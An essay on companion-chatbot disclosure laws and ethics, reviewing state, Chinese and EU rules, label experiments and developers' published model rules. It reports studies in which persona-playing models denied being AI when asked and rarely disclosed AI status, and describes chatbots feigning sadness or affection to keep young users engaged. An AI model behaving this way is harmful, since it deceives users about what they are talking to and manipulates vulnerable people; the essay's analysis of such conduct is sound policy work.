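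By September 2026 twelve states had companion chatbot laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require providers to disclose that the partner is an AI, but that the states differ on whether one disclosure is enough. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine start in 2027. Washington's will be the broadest of them on chatbots' claims to be human, because it requires providers to prevent express claims to any user, while several other states protect only minors. All but Hawaii exempt chatbots that businesses use for narrow purposes, so those eleven laws may not cover customer-service bots.

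### From labelling the chatbot to changing it

The newest American rules for children go well beyond requiring notices. On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Eichen and Leong explain that it replaces the SB 243 duties towards minors with a much longer list, most of which applies from July 2027. Operators must find out each user's age or treat everyone as a child. Those that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, and must by default switch off features such as memory of earlier conversations. According to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, the bills signed that day also limit the length of chatbot sessions.

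*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a New York law of 28 October 2026 restricts twelve categories of companion feature for users under 18. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, which described the bill after both houses had passed it, the bill bars output that suggests the AI is human, deceives a young user about the AI's "non-sentient nature", implies a relationship with the user, offers the AI's personal opinions or flatters the user. The bill's sponsor complained of chatbots that simulate sadness when a young user leaves, which makes the user feel guilty and stay longer. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) calls the restrictions "farther-reaching".

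These rules change what the chatbot says rather than how it is labelled. A companion that has forgotten the user's sister can't ask how she is, and questions like that help people feel understood. Based on the trials in which everyone knew the partner was an AI, I expect restrictions on warmth and memory to weaken bonds far more than any notice does. They would also take away some of the comfort, perhaps from the adolescents who want it most.

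China's Interim Measures on humanlike AI services also cover more than labels. Five government agencies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins. They apply to services for the Chinese public that simulate human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction, Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. The draft the regulator released for comment in December 2025 included a notice at first use and at each new login, pop-up reminders for users who seemed to be over-relying on the service, and a prompt to pause after two hours. The official aims include "healthy development" and the protection of individuals' rights, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). On the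 day the rules took effect, platforms removed the characters Chinese users had made.

### Which studies bear on which rule

The effect of a notice at the start of a chat depends on what the person would otherwise have believed. On a forum or dating app, where people assume that others are human, the notice changes that belief, so the most relevant experiments are those that compare a human label with an AI label. They suggest a small loss of closeness and a medium loss in how heard people feel. Users of a companion app already know that they are talking to an AI, so the better guide is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, in which an unmissable notice did not change how warm people found the chatbot.

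So the notice that American companion laws require at the start of a chat mostly appears where it should matter least. The EU's disclosure duty also covers bots on social networks, where it should matter most. Even there, the label experiments probably overstate the effect a little, because they compare people told "this is a human" with people told "this is an AI", while people on a forum usually aren't told which one a stranger is.

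State legislator Alex Bores explained the reasoning behind New York's reminder to Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*). He said that users know the partner is an AI but start treating it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process" of growing attached. His claim is about attachment that forms over weeks. The experiments with banners found no effect of a plain notice, which is mildly discouraging, but they lasted only one conversation and so don't test his claim.

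Experiments in which an AI poses as a person in live conversation show that a ban on denial helps only people who ask, as one of Gressel and colleagues' participants did. A chatbot named Kevin that never claims to be human, but never volunteers that it isn't, complies with the ban and deceives nearly everyone it talks to. Unless suspicion becomes much more common, a ban on denial also needs a notice at the start of the conversation.

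Someone who asks on day 30 and gets an honest reply learns both that the partner is an AI and that it went a month without saying so. Judging by the health messages in *The disclosure dilemma*, learning this late may also reduce trust in whoever withheld it, which is a reason to give notice at the start and treat honest answers as a fallback.

### What developers tell their models to do

A legally required notice usually appears on the screen around the chat. The chatbot's own answer to "Are you human?" depends on how its developer trained it and on the instructions of the business that deploys it. The large developers publish rules for how their chatbots should answer.

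Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. A business may give Claude another name and personality, and Claude may refuse to reveal which model a product runs on. But it must never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely, whatever the business's instructions. It also should not deceive users into thinking they are talking with a human, even if they never ask.

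The word "sincerely" allows for fiction. Anthropic's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions and not to role-play the user has started. If a user sets up a story in which Claude plays a ship's captain, and another character asks the captain whether he is a man or a machine, "A man, of course" is not a lie. This works well for a short story but less well for companion chatbots, where the role-play may have gone on for a year. If the woman who explained her companion's lost memory with a car crash typed "Are you real?", a model would have to guess whether she wanted the truth or the next line of the story. I think wrongly staying in character is the worse mistake, because it means lying to someone about something that matters, whereas breaking character unnecessarily only interrupts the fiction for a moment.

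OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the versions published in 2025, a model follows a business's instructions to adopt another persona unless this would materially deceive the user in a way likely to harm their interests. That test depends on harm, while Anthropic's depends on whether the user sincerely asks if they are talking to an AI. A company that wanted a comforting human persona could argue that comfort harms nobody, but that is disputed.

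The two rulebooks also cover whether an AI feels anything, which is often the more important question for attached users. OpenAI tells its models not to claim confidently that they are or aren't conscious, and to acknowledge the debate if a user presses them. New York's new law for minors treats the AI's "non-sentient nature" as settled. A chatbot that tells a 15-year-old the question is open would be following the Model Spec, but a strict regulator might call the same answer deceptive. I don't think either position is silly, because philosophers disagree about machine consciousness, and "nobody knows" may also be what a lonely teenager most wants to hear.

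### Whether the models comply

In the most direct test, by Gressel and colleagues, each model playing a person denied being an AI in all 100 tries. If the tries were independent, the true rate of honest answers would be below about 3%, but they repeated the same five questions, so they are not really independent.

These tests date from before Anthropic published its constitution, and newer models may do better. The task was also hard because the instruction to play a person and the question about being a bot came through the same channel, and a model can't tell whether the person typing is a novelist trying out a character or a widow on WhatsApp. Gressel and colleagues' setting was the second kind, but the models responded as if they were helping with fiction.

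Alex Diep's *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025) tested a less direct question. Diep gave sixteen openly available models a professional role, such as neurosurgeon or financial adviser, and had users ask where their expertise came from. Over 19,200 trials, the share of answers that disclosed an AI ranged from 2.8% for one model to 73.6% for another. At the first question, models disclosed this 30.8% of the time as a financial adviser and 3.5% as a neurosurgeon. Larger models did not reliably disclose more often. When the instructions explicitly allowed disclosure, it rose from about a quarter of answers to about two-thirds, so most of the failures to disclose came from models keeping to their assigned role, not from an inability to disclose.

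A model that stays in character when someone asks about medical school hasn't broken Anthropic's rule, because a question about training is not quite a question about being human, but it has still misled the user. In *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, Gros, Li and Yu (2021) collected more than 2,500 ways of asking whether a system is human, and found that Alexa and Google Assistant often failed to confirm that they weren't. Those older systems may not have understood the question. Today's models do, and their remaining failures are the result of choices about whose instructions come first.

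Models also make the opposite mistake of claiming too much of a mind, as they did in Moore and colleagues' chat logs. A ban on denying that one is an AI wouldn't cover any of those messages, because an AI can declare its love while being open about being an AI.

A developer's rules also apply only to the models the developer controls. Anyone can download an open model and train it to insist that it is human. People determined to deceive, such as criminals running romance scams, will ignore both the law and the developer's rules. That isn't an argument against having the rules, but it means that a chatbot's claim to be human is very weak evidence that it is.

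### Reasons to tell people

On the page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the European Commission argues that people should know when they are dealing with AI so that they can make informed decisions, adjust how far they trust it and avoid being deceived. These arguments don't all depend on the same evidence.

One ethical reason for disclosure is consent, since people agree to a conversation based on what they believe about it. Jana, the invented participant in Kleinert and colleagues' study, was willing to write about her most valuable memory to a law student called Anna, but no law student was reading. Not knowing this undermines her consent only if it would have mattered to her. Experiments on choice suggest that it often would, since people mostly chose a human's reply in Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht's studies and mostly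 chose the AI in Shi and colleagues' live chats. Failing to disclose an AI takes that choice away from people with either preference.

Protection from manipulation is an argument about consequences, so it depends on what notices achieve, and the evidence for plain ones is poor. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosure weakened the chatbot's arguments only when it revealed the chatbot's instructions. If the aim is to protect people from manipulation, notices should disclose what the chatbot is trying to get them to do, which none of the notices in the American laws described above mentions. A companion app, for example, might have to state that it earns more the longer its users stay. Users might not care, though, since warnings about flattery had little effect on people who were enjoying it.

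The third argument holds even if labels have no effect. Suppose a patient chooses a surgeon, who secretly lets a colleague operate. The operation goes equally well and the patient never finds out. Most people think the patient has still been wronged. Likewise, even if every experiment had found a label effect of zero, someone who spent months confiding in "Anna" would have a complaint against whoever invented her, for deliberately misleading them about the most basic fact of the relationship.

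A company can deceive users by not disclosing that its chatbot is an AI, even if the chatbot never lies. People assume by default, as Zhu and Molnar's readers did, that an unlabelled message comes from a person. A company that knows this and says nothing is relying on that assumption to create a false belief, which is what deception usually means. If people come to expect AI everywhere, the same silence would deceive less, but people might then have to prove they are human, which would be worse for other reasons.

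The philosopher Daniel Dennett made something like that case in a 2023 *Atlantic* essay, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*. He compared AIs that pass as people to counterfeit money, which does harm even if the person who accepts a forged note manages to spend it, because it makes people doubt everyone else's notes. The suspicion that Yan and colleagues' participants showed towards human teammates lends the idea some support. On this view, the user's consent is not enough to settle the matter, at least where the AI interacts with people who haven't consented.

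These arguments support different rules. The right not to be deceived strongly supports requiring a notice at the start of a chat and banning chatbots from denying that they are AI, wherever someone might otherwise be misled, but it hardly supports requiring repeated reminders. A woman who wrote her companion's personality herself isn't deceived about what he is, so reminding her every three hours corrects no false belief. The reminders would have to be justified by some benefit to her, which nobody has shown.

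### Objections to strict rules

The most sympathetic objection to disclosure is that if an AI label makes a kind reply feel less kind, a law requiring the label takes comfort away from people who need it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that disclosure similarly reduced cooperation. But the loss is easy to exaggerate. In Yin and colleagues' data, the label removed the extra benefit an AI's reply had when it passed as human, leaving it roughly level with a reply from an untrained stranger. Raveendhran and Foulk found that the label can even add comfort when people are dealing with minor humiliations.

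The comfort also depends on a mistaken belief, which the person may later discover. Perhaps someone would agree in advance to being deceived for their own good, as people agree to a trial in which they might get a placebo. That would justify a study or service that asked first, but not one that assumed people would have said yes, because the company benefits from assuming so.

I think a stronger objection to repeated reminders is that some adults know they are talking to an AI and would like to forget it for an hour. Pang and colleagues' participants built their relationships much as readers engage with a novel, keeping the facts in the background. Theatres don't have to interrupt a play to remind the audience that Hamlet is an actor. European law already makes similar allowances in some cases. The guidelines allow single-player game characters to go unlabelled, and Stephenson Harwood notes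 that the labelling rules are lighter for deepfakes in evidently creative or fictional works. A companion chatbot is partly a game of that kind, but a play ends, its audience goes home together, and its characters don't message people the next morning to ask why they left. The comparison works for some users but not for those who have lost sight of the fiction, and an operator can't easily tell the two groups apart.

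One compromise would be a clear start notice that nobody can switch off, an honest answer to any sincere question, and reminders that an adult may decline. New York's law, as written, doesn't let users decline reminders. That option would suit users in the "magic circle" but also those who most need interrupting, so the case for the compromise depends on a guess about which group is larger. Operators could still send reminders to users in distress if they can detect distress well, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear the effect of notices at exactly those moments.

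A notice can satisfy the law without informing anyone. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message that is always there. Whether people see a notice probably depends on its design, since nearly everyone remembered Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's ten-second card, but many recruits in other experiments missed or forgot a label. Companies have an incentive to choose a design that people miss. New York requires the notice to be "clear and conspicuous", but its section on notices sets no minimum time on screen, so a small grey line might well comply, even for someone chatting for the 200th evening.

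Even a notice that everybody reads can be uninformative. "You are not communicating with a human" is new information to a person on a dating app, but a Replika subscriber already knows it. She may not know that the company can change the companion overnight, that it tends to agree with her, or who can read what she has told it. A rule that requires only the label lets the operator meet its duty by repeating what she already knows. The notices may even help the operator defend itself in court or ease its own conscience, since a user who was reminded every day for a year can hardly complain that she forgot.

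California's and New York's new rules for children suggest that legislators there think disclosure is not enough. Within a year or so of requiring notices, they moved to regulate chatbots' memory, flattery and feigned sadness. These rules intervene more heavily than labels and, unlike labels, raise the question of who decides how kind a machine may be to a child.
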